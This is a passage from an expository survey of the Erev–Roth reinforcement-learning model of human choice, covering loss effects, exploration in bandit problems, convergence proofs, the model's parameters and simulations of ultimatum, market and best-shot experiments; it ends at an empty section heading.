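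One possible explanation was that people measure payoffs from zero when zero is a possible payoff, and otherwise from the worst payoff. The experiments with 50 scattered zero-payoff trials, described earlier, tested this idea. The added zeros should have restored the difference between gains and losses, but again there was none. These results also count against the idea that people subtract the minimum payoff. In the task that paid 6 or 2, adding a possible payoff of zero lowers the minimum from 2 to 0. The reinforcements then change from 4 and 0 to 6 and 2, which should slow learning. However, each group had only nine participants, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

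Refitting the reference-point model did not solve the problem. Matching the slow groups required raising φ from 0.001 to 0.075, so that a player forgets half of her experience in about 9 rounds instead of about 700. With so much forgetting, the model now reproduced the original advantage of playing for 2 or −2 only in the first hundred trials.

Erev and colleagues therefore let the speed of adjustment vary. Their most elaborate version divides a running average of recent reinforcements by a measure of how much they vary. When this ratio is high, the player both forgets and moves her reference point faster. With the fitted φ of 0.09, she keeps 91% of each propensity from one round to the next if the ratio is 1, and 83% if it is 2. A player who earns 6 or 2 soon forgets the nearly equal reinforcements of her first rounds.

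### Averages instead of totals, and the effect of noise

The rival model makes each propensity the average of what a strategy has earned. If a player has chosen strategy *k* C_k times and then receives *x* from it, the new propensity is

q_k(t + 1) = {q_k(t)[C_k + N(1)] + x} / [C_k + N(1) + 1],

where N(1) is the number of plays that the initial propensity counts for. The model starts every propensity at the average payoff from random choice. With N(1) = 30, a first win of 4 in the 4-or-0 task raises a propensity from 2 to 2.065, and a first win of 104 in the 104-or-100 task raises it from 102 to 102.065. Combined with the exponential choice rule, which depends only on differences between propensities, the average makes any added constant irrelevant.

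Choices depend on how noisy payoffs are, as well as on their averages. In *On Adaptation, Maximization, and Reinforcement Learning Among Cognitive Strategies*, Erev and Barron (2005) list a payoff variability effect among people's robust departures from the best choice. When payoffs vary a lot, choices move towards random. The guessing task shows how noise makes learning harder. The rare colour is correct on 30% of trials, so a short run of trials can easily favour it, which could not happen if the same colour were always correct.

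The basic model largely fails to reproduce this effect. A strategy that pays 4 with probability 0.7 adds the same amount per play to its propensity, on average, as one that always pays 2.8. The average-payoff model can even predict the opposite effect. In the 4-or-0 task, the common colour is worth 1.6 points more per guess than the rare one. With λ, the sensitivity of exponential choice, set at 1, a player eventually guesses the common colour 83% of the time. If one option always paid 1 and the other always paid nothing, the difference would be 1 point, and she would choose the better option only 73% of the time, even though the constant payoffs make it obvious which option is better.

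Erev and colleagues corrected this by dividing every propensity by payoff variability, the average distance between the payoffs a player has received and her running average payoff. Its starting value is based on random choice, and is 2 in the 4-or-0 task and 0.5 in the task with certain payoffs. The differences that determine choice become 1.6/2 = 0.8 in the 4-or-0 task and 1/0.5 = 2 in the certain task. With λ still at 1, the player would choose the better option 69% of the time in the first and 88% in the second. In the certain task, variability then falls as she settles on the better option, which makes her choices still more consistent. Multiplying all payoffs by ten has little effect because the propensities and the variability grow together.

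To bring back the effect of losses, Erev and colleagues added a third strategy to the two colours: choose whichever colour has led to losses less often. The player learns when to use it as she learns about the other strategies, and ignores it when she cannot reliably rank the colours by their losses.

| Payoff for a correct and a wrong guess | Losses when guessing the common colour | Losses when guessing the rare colour | Observed learning |
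|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | never | never | slow |
| 2 and −2 | 30% of guesses | 70% of guesses | faster |
| 0 and −4 | 30% of guesses | 70% of guesses | faster |
| 6 and 2 | never | never | slow |
| −2 and −6 | always | always | slow |

Learning was faster exactly where avoiding losses favours the common colour. Erev and colleagues devised this strategy after seeing the data, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They therefore fitted every model to the nine guessing tasks and used those parameters to predict thirteen two-person games: the twelve that Erev and Roth had analysed in 1998, and the new version of the two-strategy game, in which players could lose. The table again gives typical errors in percentage points.

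| Model | Nine guessing tasks (fitted) | New game (predicted) | Twelve earlier games (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving reference point, refitted | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| Variable forgetting only | 4.4 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Variable reference-point speed only | 5.0 | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Both variable | 4.1 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Average payoff with loss avoidance | 3.5 | 5.0 | 9.7 |

With only two fitted parameters, N(1) and λ, the average-payoff model did best on the guessing tasks and the new game. The version with both speeds variable did best on the twelve earlier games, but it wrongly predicted that nearly all learning in the guessing tasks would happen in the first 200 trials. Compared with the simpler reference-point model, it fitted the guessing tasks only slightly better and predicted the new game worse. Encouragingly, all five models, using parameters fitted to individual guessing, predicted the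 twelve games nearly as well as models that Erev and Roth had fitted directly to those games, which had errors of about 8 to 10 points.

How much dividing by variability helps depends on the tasks. In the 2007 test on randomly drawn games, Erev and colleagues used a related measure, the average gap between the payoff received and the best recent payoff from either action. Using it reduced the mean squared prediction error only from 0.0274 to 0.0273. All those games paid either 4 cents or nothing, so differences in variability could have little effect.

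### Weight or attention

In both models, a loss is something to avoid. Yechiam and Hochman (2011), in *Loss-aversion or loss-attention*, propose instead that losses make people attend more closely to the whole task. In the exponential choice rule, this greater attention corresponds to a higher λ, with the reinforcements unchanged. The guessing experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because the colour that lost more often was also the worse choice.

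They therefore put the losses on the better option. It paid 200 half the time and otherwise gained or lost 1, depending on the condition, while the alternative paid about 35 every time. Students chose the better option more often when it could lose 1, although a player who simply dislikes losses should choose it less often. The benefit was smaller when the worse option carried the loss. Yechiam and Hochman attribute this difference to a contrast effect that makes a large gain look more attractive beside a small loss. Performance still improved in further experiments that added a similar loss to all the options.

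Physiological evidence also supports this. *Losses as modulators of attention* (Yechiam and Hochman, 2012) describes an experiment in which people chose 60 times between a gamble that won or lost 1 and a gamble that won or lost 2. They chose the safer gamble 54% of the time, so they hardly avoided the larger losses. Yet their pupils were wider and their hearts beat faster after losses than after equal gains.

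Losses do not always improve choices. In 1997 Richard Thaler and colleagues found that people preferred a safer fund that returned 0.25% to one that returned 1% on average but occasionally lost money. According to *Loss Aversion, Diminishing Sensitivity, and the Effect of Experience on Repeated Decisions*, adding a constant large enough to remove the losses made the riskier fund more attractive. This fits loss aversion better than attention, although Yechiam and Hochman cite the criticism that the design confounded the presence of losses with the size of the payoffs.

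Several of these models have trouble explaining a result from Haruvy and Erev (2002). People learned to choose a sure loss of 10 over a sure loss of 11 much faster than they learned to choose a sure gain of 11 over a sure gain of 10. Subtracting the minimum payoff gives reinforcements of 1 and 0 in both cases, so it predicts no difference. A rule that counts losses cannot rank two options that always lose. A reference point that starts at zero predicts the right direction, as does greater attention when payoffs are losses. But neither explains why a similar shift from gains to losses made no difference when the payoffs were 6 and 2.

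### What the corrections cost

Subtracting the minimum adds no fitted parameter to the basic model, but the reference-point model has seven parameters. Erev and colleagues fitted five and fixed the other two, the starting reference point and the floor that keeps propensities positive.

A moving reference point also makes the order of payoffs matter, unlike in the basic model. A payoff of 3 can be a reward in round 10 and a punishment in round 200. Other people's earnings may matter too. Bereby-Meyer and Erev report that in some settings people behave as if a profit of 4 points were a reward only when others earn less. A model that allowed for this would need to include other people's earnings, which the basic model does not use.

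The average-payoff model has fewer parameters but drops accumulation, so it loses the near-linear relation between choices and total reward that Roth and Erev had built into the basic model. The modeller must also specify which strategies people are learning about. Erev and Barron extended this approach in 2005 to a model in which people learn which of several ways of deciding to use. *Instance-Based Decision Making Model of Repeated Binary Choice* questions whether that is necessary and reports that a model that decides from stored past experiences reproduces the payoff variability effect without a list of strategies or a reinforcement rule for choosing among them.

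## Exploration and exploitation: randomness, experimentation and forgetting

Someone who learns only from her own payoffs learns nothing about a strategy until she plays it. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, describe a dilemma between exploration (trying actions in search of profitable ones) and exploitation (taking the action that has paid best so far). The simplest case is the two-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine whose arms each pay out with their own unknown probability. In every round the player pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, considered clinical trials a more worthwhile application of the problem, with treatments as the arms and patients as the rounds.

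Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6, arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise they pay nothing. A player who tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the better average can get stuck on B permanently. For one such player in five, A fails and B succeeds on the first tries. A's average is then zero and B's always stays above zero, so she never returns to A.

The basic model avoids this trap only because its choices are random. Every strategy starts with a positive propensity, so it always has some chance of being chosen. As A's propensity outgrows B's, the chance of choosing B shrinks, so the player explores less even though the model has no rule for reducing exploration. How quickly exploration declines does not depend on how much she knows. A player with propensities of 90 for A and 10 for B chooses B with probability 1/10, whether B's 10 points come from twenty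 pulls or are its initial propensity.

### How fast exploration fades

Let A and B have mean rewards m1 and m2, with m1 > m2 > 0. In each round, A's propensity grows on average by m1·q_A / (q_A + q_B), and B's by m2·q_B / (q_A + q_B). Dividing the second rate by the first gives

dq_B / dq_A = (m2/m1) · (q_B / q_A),

and the solution is q_B = c·q_A^(m2/m1) for some constant *c*. Nearly all rounds eventually go to A, so q_A grows in proportion to the number of rounds, *n*. B's propensity therefore grows like n^(m2/m1). Each pull of B adds m2 to it on average, so the number of pulls grows at the same rate.

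This argument treats random growth as smooth, but the result is exact. May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, proved that the number of pulls of the worse arm, divided by n^(m2/m1), converges to a positive random number. The probability of pulling that arm falls in proportion to n^(m2/m1 − 1). In simulations, the random limit differs between runs, and its distribution is an open problem. *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs* (2008) obtains convergence rates for more than two arms.

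With means of 0.6 and 0.5, the exponent is 5/6, so the player pulls the worse arm on the order of 100,000 times in a million rounds. If each propensity grows exactly at its expected rate, she pulls it about 118,000 times when she starts with propensities of 1 and 1, and about 149,000 times when she starts with 5 and 5. Initial strength therefore has a lasting effect on the total, even though its effect on each new payoff fades.

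Much less exploration would be enough. Lai and Robbins proved that a rule that does well whatever the arms' means must, in the long run, pull an inferior arm about (ln n)/I times on average. The number *I* measures how quickly results from the worse arm show that it is not as good as the better one. For arms that pay 1 or 0,

I = m2·ln(m2/m1) + (1 − m2)·ln[(1 − m2)/(1 − m1)].

For means of 0.6 and 0.5, *I* is 0.0204. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so an efficient rule needs about 680 pulls of B. Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that reach this limit. The table compares the two rates for this bandit and for an easier one with the guessing task's probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. The figures for the basic model leave out the random constant, so they give only the order of magnitude.

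| Rounds | Basic model, 0.6 and 0.5 | Efficient rule, 0.6 and 0.5 | Basic model, 0.7 and 0.3 | Efficient rule, 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,200 | 450 | 52 | 27 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 680 | 370 | 41 |
| 1 billion | 32 million | 1,000 | 7,200 | 61 |

The gap in earnings is less dramatic. Each pull of B yields 0.1 fewer wins on average than a pull of A, so 100,000 pulls of B lose 10,000 of the 600,000 wins expected from pulling only A, or less than 2%. An efficient rule, however, would lose only about 68 wins.

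The basic model can learn slowly. On the average path from initial propensities of 5 and 5, a player chooses A with probability 0.65 after 500 rounds and needs about five million rounds to reach 0.90. A theorem about the model's long-run behavior is therefore of little use for predicting choices in an experiment of a few hundred rounds, unless the strategies differ a lot.

The rate depends on the ratio of the means, so the zero point matters here too. If each arm paid 1 more in every round, the means would be 1.6 and 1.5 and the exponent would be 15/16. The player would then pull the worse arm on the order of 420,000 times in a million rounds, although the problem would be no harder. Subtracting the smallest possible payoff from every payoff removes this effect.

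A simple rule can explore efficiently. Auer and colleagues analysed one that scores each arm by its average reward plus a bonus of √(2 ln n / n_j), where n is the total number of pulls so far and n_j is the number of pulls of that arm. The player always pulls the arm with the highest score. An arm's bonus rises slowly while she neglects it and falls when she tries it, which steers her towards the arms she knows least about. For the bandit with means of 0.6 and 0.5, their result limits pulls of the worse arm to an average of at most about 11,000 in a million. This limit holds for any number of pulls, while Lai and Robbins's result describes only the long run. Unlike the basic model, the rule requires the player to count how often she has tried each arm.

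### Proofs that the better arm wins

For a single player facing fixed odds, the basic model eventually finds the better arm. Durham and colleagues proved this in 1998 for their clinical-trial urn, in which only a success adds a ball. Hopkins and Posch describe the method, which turns the urn into a process in continuous time. Each ball has its own clock, which rings at random times with the same average frequency as the others, and the player draws the ball whose clock rings next. This keeps the draw probabilities the same but lets the two colours multiply independently. The number of balls for A grows like e^(m1·t) and the number for B like e^(m2·t), so B's share goes to zero because m1 > m2. Eliminating *t* shows that the number for B grows like the number for A raised to the power m2/m1, the same power as before.

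Several economists had tried a different method, but their proofs had a gap. They compared the player's random path with the smooth path of her average behaviour, which leads to A from any starting point where A has a positive probability. One standard theorem would complete the proof if the smooth path led to A from every starting point, but a path that starts where A has probability zero stays there. Another theorem, by Robin Pemantle, rules out convergence to an unstable point if random shocks keep pushing the process away from it, but here the shocks die out as the player becomes certain to choose B.

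Hopkins and Posch showed that the gap in the earlier arguments was serious, because Arthur's growing-sum rule has essentially the same average path as the basic model but can settle on the worse action if the sum is small enough. They then proved that the probability of choosing a suboptimal action always goes to zero in the basic model, so the earlier conclusions were right despite the faulty arguments for them. Alan Beggs had already closed the gap for a single player in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* (2005), which also covers play against general opponents.

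These two proofs assume that every payoff exceeds some positive minimum. This excludes arms that sometimes give a payoff of zero, and any version of the model that subtracts the smallest payoff, because the worst outcome then gives zero reinforcement. Oyarzun and Ruf (2018), in *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates*, proved convergence without this assumption. May and Flournoy showed that if both arms have the same mean, the share of pulls settles at a random value strictly between 0 and 1.

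The guarantee covers only a player who learns alone. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2010), in *Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink*, consider players who also add their neighbours' payoffs to their own propensities, and note that such a learner may fail, depending on who her neighbours are. Suppose her one neighbour always pulls B. Even if she pulls A with probability 0.9, A accounts for only 0.54 of the 1.09 points she records in an average round, just under half. A's share of the new points is always smaller than its current share of her propensities, so she drifts towards B.

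### Locking in on the worse arm

The proofs also depend on step sizes that shrink over time. A constant step size, as in Cross's version of the Bush–Mosteller rule, can make a player settle permanently on one strategy, even when rewards are uncertain. In Oyarzun and Ruf's example, a success moves the player's probability of repeating her choice a fixed fraction of the way towards one, and a failure changes nothing. Her probability of choosing the better strategy rises on average in every round, but she may still end up choosing only the worse one.

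The risk can be large. With success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a weight of 0.2 and equal chances at the start, nearly three players in ten lock in on B. With a weight of 0.02, only about one in ten thousand does, but the average path from 0.50 to 0.90 takes about 1,100 rounds instead of 110. Oyarzun and Ruf proved in general that small enough steps make the risk as low as one likes, and that steps shrinking like 1/*t* remove it.

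In the basic model, while a player keeps choosing B, the probability that she chooses A falls only about as fast as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of rounds played. These probabilities add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so she is certain to return to A eventually.

One drawback of shrinking steps is that a player with a long history hardly responds to anything new. In *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size*, Chasparis (2017) keeps the step constant, so that old experience fades, and has the player choose completely at random with a small probability in each round. The player therefore keeps sampling every action, however low its probability has fallen. In games, these random choices prevent players from getting stuck at a combination of pure strategies that is not an equilibrium.

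Roth and Erev approached the problem descriptively. They wanted predictions that did not depend on events too rare to observe, and they added parameters for a cutoff, experimentation and forgetting to the basic model, mostly studying them separately.

### The cutoff

If a strategy's probability falls below the cutoff, μ, the model sets its probability and propensity to zero, and the player never explores it again. Roth and Erev set μ at 0.01. Without a cutoff, the model's long-run behaviour can depend on choices that have almost no chance of appearing in the data, or on rounding errors in the computer. A cutoff also allows play to settle in finite time.

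The cutoff can also remove the wrong strategy. Roth and Erev's example is a strictly dominated strategy, one that always pays less than some alternative. If it pays a small positive amount and the player happens to choose it many times in a row, its probability can come so close to 1 that the cutoff removes every better strategy.

The chance that the cutoff eliminates the better arm depends on the initial strength. If a player of the bandit starts with a propensity of 0.01 for each arm, her first win lowers the other arm's probability to 0.01/1.02, or 0.0098. This is below the cutoff of 0.01, so she drops that arm at once. In 45% of cases the first win comes from B, and she drops A, the better arm. If she starts with a propensity of 5 for each arm, one arm needs 491 wins before she drops another that has won nothing. The cutoff then hardly matters when the arms are similar, because on the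 average path B's probability would fall below 0.01 only after about eight trillion rounds. If B paid with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, this would take about 2,100 rounds.

### Experimentation

The experimentation parameter, ε, has the opposite effect and keeps strategies in use. Part of each reinforcement goes to strategies that the player did not choose. In the 1995 version, it goes only to the neighbours of the chosen strategy. If a proposer in the simplified ultimatum game demands 7, the responder accepts, and ε is 0.05, then 95% of the payoff of 7, or 6.65, is added to the propensity for demanding 7. The propensities for demanding 6 and 8 each increase by 0.175.

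Roth and Erev based local experimentation on what psychologists call generalisation: rewarding one response also strengthens similar ones. They cite a 1956 study of pigeons by Guttman and Kalish. They also allow ε to be read as error. Local experimentation requires an order among the strategies and a separate rule for the two ends of that order. After a successful demand of 9, the highest possible, the share that a demand of 10 would have received stays with 9. This slightly biases proposers towards higher demands. Roth and Erev chose an upward bias because their model's demands stayed well below 9 even so, and a downward bias might have been mistaken for the cause.

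Where strategies have no natural order, the model can spread the share equally over all the strategies not chosen. With nine possible demands, each of the eight that the proposer did not make would get 0.35/8, or about 0.044. A demand of 1 would then gain reinforcement when a demand of 7 succeeded.

It is tempting to read ε as the proportion of rounds that the player spends exploring, but it is a share of the reinforcement, and the two can differ greatly. With two arms, her probability *p* of choosing A settles where A's share of new reinforcement equals *p*:

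p = [(1 − ε)·m1·p + ε·m2·(1 − p)] / [m1·p + m2·(1 − p)].

The solution is 1 − ε if B never pays, but if B pays nearly as well as A, the shared reinforcement largely cancels A's small advantage. The table shows the result for means of 0.6 and 0.5, alongside figures for ε-greedy, a rule from the bandit literature in which the player picks an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the best average. The ε-greedy figures assume that the player has already identified the better arm.

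| ε | Long-run probability of A, Erev–Roth model | Long-run probability of A, ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.975 |
| 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

With ε at 0.20, the player in the Erev–Roth model ends up doing only slightly better than someone tossing a coin. With ε at 0.05, the limit matters only after many rounds, since even the basic model needs about 18,000 rounds on the average path to reach 0.77.

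With constant exploration, the loss under both rules grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Auer and colleagues showed that ε-greedy achieves a logarithmic loss if ε falls like 1/*n*, but the right starting level depends on how far apart the arms' means are. In their simulations of 100,000 plays, a well-tuned version of this rule was nearly always the best, but a poorly tuned one quickly got worse. Roth and Erev kept ε constant, but they were trying to describe people, who may well keep trying inferior options.

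### Forgetting

The basic model gives a player's first payoff and her latest one the same weight for ever. Forgetting changes this by multiplying every propensity by 1 − φ in each round. Like the rescaling in Arthur's rule, this leaves her current choice probabilities as they were, but it limits how large the propensities become. If her average payoff is x̄, the sum of her propensities stops growing when the amount she forgets, φS, equals the amount she gains, x̄. So

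S ≈ x̄ / φ.

With Roth and Erev's forgetting parameter φ of 0.001, the sum of a player's propensities levels off at about 1,000 times her average payoff. From then on, an average payoff is about 0.001 of that sum, and the learning curve stops flattening.

Experimentation and forgetting help a player adapt when conditions change. Suppose a player starts with propensities of 5 for both A and B. A pays 1 in every round and B pays nothing, until their payoffs swap after 10,000 rounds. In the basic model, A has a propensity of nearly 10,000 by then and keeps it after it stops paying. On the average path, the player needs about 86,000 more rounds before she chooses B half the time. Experimentation with ε at 0.05 shortens this to about 38,000 rounds, because B has a higher propensity at the time of the swap. Adding forgetting with φ at 0.001 shortens it to about 1,600.

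Forgetting without experimentation would again risk locking the player into one strategy. Once the sum of propensities has levelled off, the model behaves much like a constant-step rule, and the propensity of a neglected strategy shrinks by the same fraction in every round. Roth and Erev used forgetting (φ) only together with a positive experimentation parameter (ε), which keeps giving some reinforcement to neglected strategies near the successful one.

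Forgetting has become a standard part of models of human and animal choice. In the most basic model in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025), the value of each action moves a fraction α of the way towards the latest reward signal. Each update therefore shrinks the old value by a factor of 1 − α before adding the new reward, weighted by α.

### The three-parameter model and zero payoffs

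The three-parameter model combines initial strength, experimentation and forgetting, and has no cutoff. If a player with *K* strategies plays strategy *k* and receives the reinforcement *R*, her propensities become

- q_k(t + 1) = (1 − φ)·q_k(t) + (1 − ε)·R for the strategy she played, and
- q_j(t + 1) = (1 − φ)·q_j(t) + ε·R/(K − 1) for each of the others.

After updating the propensities, the player chooses each strategy with probability proportional to its propensity. All strategies start with the same propensity, set by the initial strength parameter S(1) and the average payoff. When the experimentation parameter ε and the forgetting parameter φ are both zero, this is the basic model.

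*Market Power and Efficiency in a Computational Electricity Market* (Nicolaisen, Petrov and Tesfatsion, 2001), a study of simulated electricity traders, describes a weakness in the formula. If a trader's offer fails and *R* is zero, both added terms vanish, including the one for experimentation, which is a share of the reinforcement. Every propensity then shrinks by the same factor, so her choice probabilities stay the same and she learns nothing from the failed offer, however often it fails.

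This matters in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices and a trader earns nothing unless her offer finds a match. Traders begin with many prices that have no chance of a match and need to learn to avoid them. In separate simulations by Deddy Koesrindartoto, the market stayed inefficient over 1,000 rounds under some parameter values because traders kept making offers that could not succeed. The problem also arises outside auctions, since any version of the model that subtracts the smallest payoff gives zero reinforcement whenever the worst outcome occurs.

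A smaller defect appears at high values of ε. If ε equals (K − 1)/K, the chosen strategy and each of the others receive the same reinforcement, R/K, so the player cannot learn which one produced the payoff. With two strategies, this happens at ε = 0.5.

Nicolaisen and colleagues repaired both defects by changing only the second line of the update. A strategy that the player did not choose now gains a fraction of its own propensity instead of a fraction of the payoff:

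q_j(t + 1) = (1 − φ)·q_j(t) + ε·q_j(t)/(K − 1).

Suppose five strategies each have a propensity of 10, with φ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. After a payoff of zero, the original rule lowers all five propensities to 9, so the chosen strategy keeps its probability of 0.20. Under the modified rule, the chosen strategy's propensity falls to 9 but the others fall only to 9.5, so the failure reduces its probability to about 0.19. The modification came about by accident. Early versions of the paper reported using the original rule, but the computer code was later found to contain this small change.

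The repair works only for some parameter values. The propensity of an unused strategy changes by the factor 1 − φ + ε/(K − 1) each round, which exceeds 1 whenever ε/(K − 1) is larger than φ. With two strategies, φ = 0.001 and ε = 0.2, an unused strategy's propensity grows by almost 20% a round, whatever the payoffs. The propensities soon become much larger than the payoffs, and the player then chooses each strategy about half the time. The modified rule therefore needs either many strategies or fast forgetting. Nicolaisen and colleagues found that it generally produced efficient markets, but they tested it on simulated traders, so their results do not show whether people respond to zero payoffs in this way.

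## First test: three sequential games in the laboratory

Roth and Erev first compared the model with human behaviour in three games in which players move in turn. All three have a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which one side takes nearly all the money. People approached that equilibrium in two of the games but stayed far from it in the third, so the equilibrium alone could not explain the difference.

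### Three games with one-sided equilibria

The data for two of the games come from *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* by Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), who ran an ultimatum game and a market game in Israel, Slovenia (then part of Yugoslavia), the United States and Japan. In the ultimatum game, a proposer and a responder had 1,000 tokens to divide. In the market game, a group of buyers, usually nine, each offered one seller a price for an object worth 1,000 tokens to any of them and nothing to the seller. The seller could accept or reject the highest offer. If she accepted, the highest bidder got the object and earned its value minus the price. A lottery settled ties. All the buyers then learned the price, whereas bargainers in the ultimatum game learned only the result of their own negotiation.

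Amounts were multiples of 5 tokens. At a perfect equilibrium, the proposer's demand in the ultimatum game and the price in the market game are each 995 or 1,000. In both games, any other offer can be part of a Nash equilibrium that is not perfect.

The data for the third game, called best shot, come from Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*. Player 1 chooses how many units of a public good to provide, and player 2 sees this before making her own choice. Only the larger of the two quantities counts, and both players benefit from it, but each pays $0.82 for every unit she provides. The first unit is worth $1.00 to each player, the second $0.95, the third $0.90, and so on. If player 1 provides nothing, player 2 does best to provide four units, because the fourth is worth $0.85 and the fifth only $0.80. Player 1 then earns $3.70 and player 2 earns $0.42. If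 player 1 provides anything, player 2 does best to provide nothing. At the perfect equilibrium, player 1 therefore provides nothing and player 2 provides four units.

In all three experiments, people played ten rounds in the same role against changing opponents. Prasnikar and Roth ran the best-shot game with full information, where players knew that they both had the same payoff table, and with partial information, where they knew only their own payoffs.

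### What people did

In the market game, the first offers varied widely, but by round 10 play had reached equilibrium in all four countries. The share of offers at the highest feasible prices ranged from almost 40% in one country to over 70% in another. In the best-shot game, the perfect equilibrium was the most common outcome by round 10 under both conditions. Play moved towards it faster with full information, where every player 1 had learned before the last round to provide nothing.

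Demands in the ultimatum game did not approach 1,000. In round 1, the most common demand was 500 in every country. By round 10, it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia but had risen to 600 in Israel, and Japan had peaks at 550 and 600. The distributions differed significantly between every pair of countries except the United States and Slovenia. Experience therefore made the countries less alike in the ultimatum game. In the market game, Roth and colleagues found no differences between countries that affected payoffs.

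### Simulating the experiments

Roth and Erev simplified the games before simulating them, because ten rounds of data were too few to estimate how likely people were to use each of hundreds of strategies. In the simplified ultimatum game, the players have ten units to divide. In the market game, buyers choose among eleven prices from 0.25 to 9.75. Roth and Erev left out the seller because no seller in the experiment had rejected an offer. In the best-shot game, player 1 provides 0, 2 or 4 units, and player 2 has 27 strategies, each specifying a response of 0, 2 or 4 units to each of player 1's choices.

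Roth and Erev estimated the starting propensities from the first two rounds of each experiment. For proposers and buyers, these were the shares of demands or offers at each level. They could not observe the largest demand each responder would have accepted, so they inferred the responders' propensities from how the rejection rate rose with the demand. In Israel, for example, responders rejected 43% of demands of 7 and 50% of demands of 8, which implies that 7% would accept 7 but not 8. Where the rejection rate fell as demands rose, they pooled neighbouring demands.

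The simulated players changed partners every round, as in the experiments. The two-person games had ten players in each role, and the market game had two markets of ten buyers each. Roth and Erev ran 100 simulations per condition for each of three versions of the model: one with a cutoff, one with local experimentation, and one with experimentation and forgetting. In the market game, they let every buyer reinforce the winning price, because losing buyers would otherwise learn nothing.

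The table gives average probabilities from the version with experimentation and forgetting. The other two versions gave values within 0.03 of these.

| Choice | First two rounds of the experiment | Simulated round 10 | Simulated round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot, full information: player 1 provides 0 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Best shot, full information: player 2 responds to 0 with 4 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
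| Best shot, partial information: player 1 provides 0 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Best shot, partial information: player 2 responds to 0 with 4 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Market, Israel: a buyer offers 9.75 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Market, United States: a buyer offers 9.75 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

The simulations moved in the right direction in both games, and faster in the best-shot game with full information than with partial information. But people learned faster than the model did, and Roth and Erev were generous in describing the fit after ten rounds as close. In round 10 of the market game, almost 40% of offers were top offers even in the country with the fewest, while the simulated American buyers offered 9.75 only 8% of the time.

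The model fits worst in the best-shot game with partial information. The perfect equilibrium was the most common outcome in the experiment by round 10, but in the simulations it had a probability of only about 0.52 × 0.18, or 9%. The published figures are also hard to reconcile with each other, because the probability of player 2's best response to 0 falls from 0.33 to 0.18 even though that response earns her more than either alternative.

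The next table compares the most common demand in the ultimatum game experiment with simulations of the same version of the game, on the simplified ten-unit scale.

| Country | Experiment, round 10 | Simulated average, round 10 | Runs above 5, round 10 | Runs above 5, round 100 | Runs above 5, round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 6 | 5.49 | 49% | 71% | 94% |
| Japan | 5.5 and 6 | 5.16 | 16% | 21% | 52% |
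| United States | 5 | 5.10 | 10% | 32% | 64% |
| Slovenia | 5 | 5.01 | 1% | 5% | 31% |

Roth and Erev call the simulated averages mean demands, but the numbers match the average of each run's most common demand. If that demand is 6 in 49 runs and 5 in the other 51, the average is 5.49. The mean of all demands was higher, and in Israel it was already about 6.3 in the first two rounds of the experiment.

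The simulated countries diverge because their estimated starting propensities differ. In Israel, responders accepted 92% of demands of 5 or 6, so a demand of 6 earned 5.5 on average and a demand of 5 earned 4.6. In Slovenia, they accepted 81% of these demands, which gives averages of 4.9 and 4.1. A demand of 6 was therefore the most profitable in both countries, earning 20% more than a demand of 5. But in Israel 28% of the first demands were for 6 and 37% for 5, while in Slovenia the shares were 20% and 60%. The most common demand moved from 5 to 6 by about round 4 in a typical Israeli run, but in most Slovenian runs it was still 5 after 1,000 rounds.

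### Why high demands disappear first

In the ultimatum game, a proposer learns much faster from a successful moderate demand than a responder learns from accepting a low offer. With an initial strength of 10, a successful demand of 5 moves the proposer a third of the way towards always demanding 5. Accepting a demand of 9 earns the responder 1 and moves her only an eleventh of the way towards always using the strategy she just used. A rejected demand of 9 changes neither player's propensities, so high demands become less likely as the proposer succeeds with moderate ones.

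As high demands become rare, responders have even less reason to learn to accept them. Two strategies that differ only in their response to a demand of 9 earn the same amount if nobody demands 9, so the responder's propensities for them drift at random. In one run of the cutoff version, the proposer settled on demanding 7 after 26,865 rounds even though the responder would have accepted 8. Neither player could discover this, because the proposer no longer demanded 8.

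In the best-shot game, player 2 also has little at stake, but player 1 lacks an attractive compromise. If player 2 adds nothing, player 1 earns $0.31 by providing two units and $0.42 by providing four. In the first two rounds with partial information, when player 1 provided nothing, player 2 provided 0, 2 or 4 units equally often. Providing nothing therefore earned player 1 about $1.88 on average, so she had good reason to keep doing it even though player 2 often did not give the best response.

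In the market game, competition between the buyers prevents a compromise. An offer of 8 would leave a buyer with a profit of 2, but it earns nothing if another buyer offers 9. The highest price earns a buyer little, but only that price keeps winning, so the propensity to offer it grows while the propensities to offer other prices stop growing.

To check that these differences did not come from the starting values, Roth and Erev simulated all three games with random initial propensities. Buyers in the market game quickly reached the highest price. In the best-shot game, the median probability that player 1 provided nothing was above 0.90 by round 300. The ultimatum game, by contrast, stayed far from the perfect equilibrium for thousands of rounds, and its outcome depended on the initial propensities. These results are stronger evidence of a structural difference between the games than the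 model's close fit to the data from any one country.

### The intermediate term

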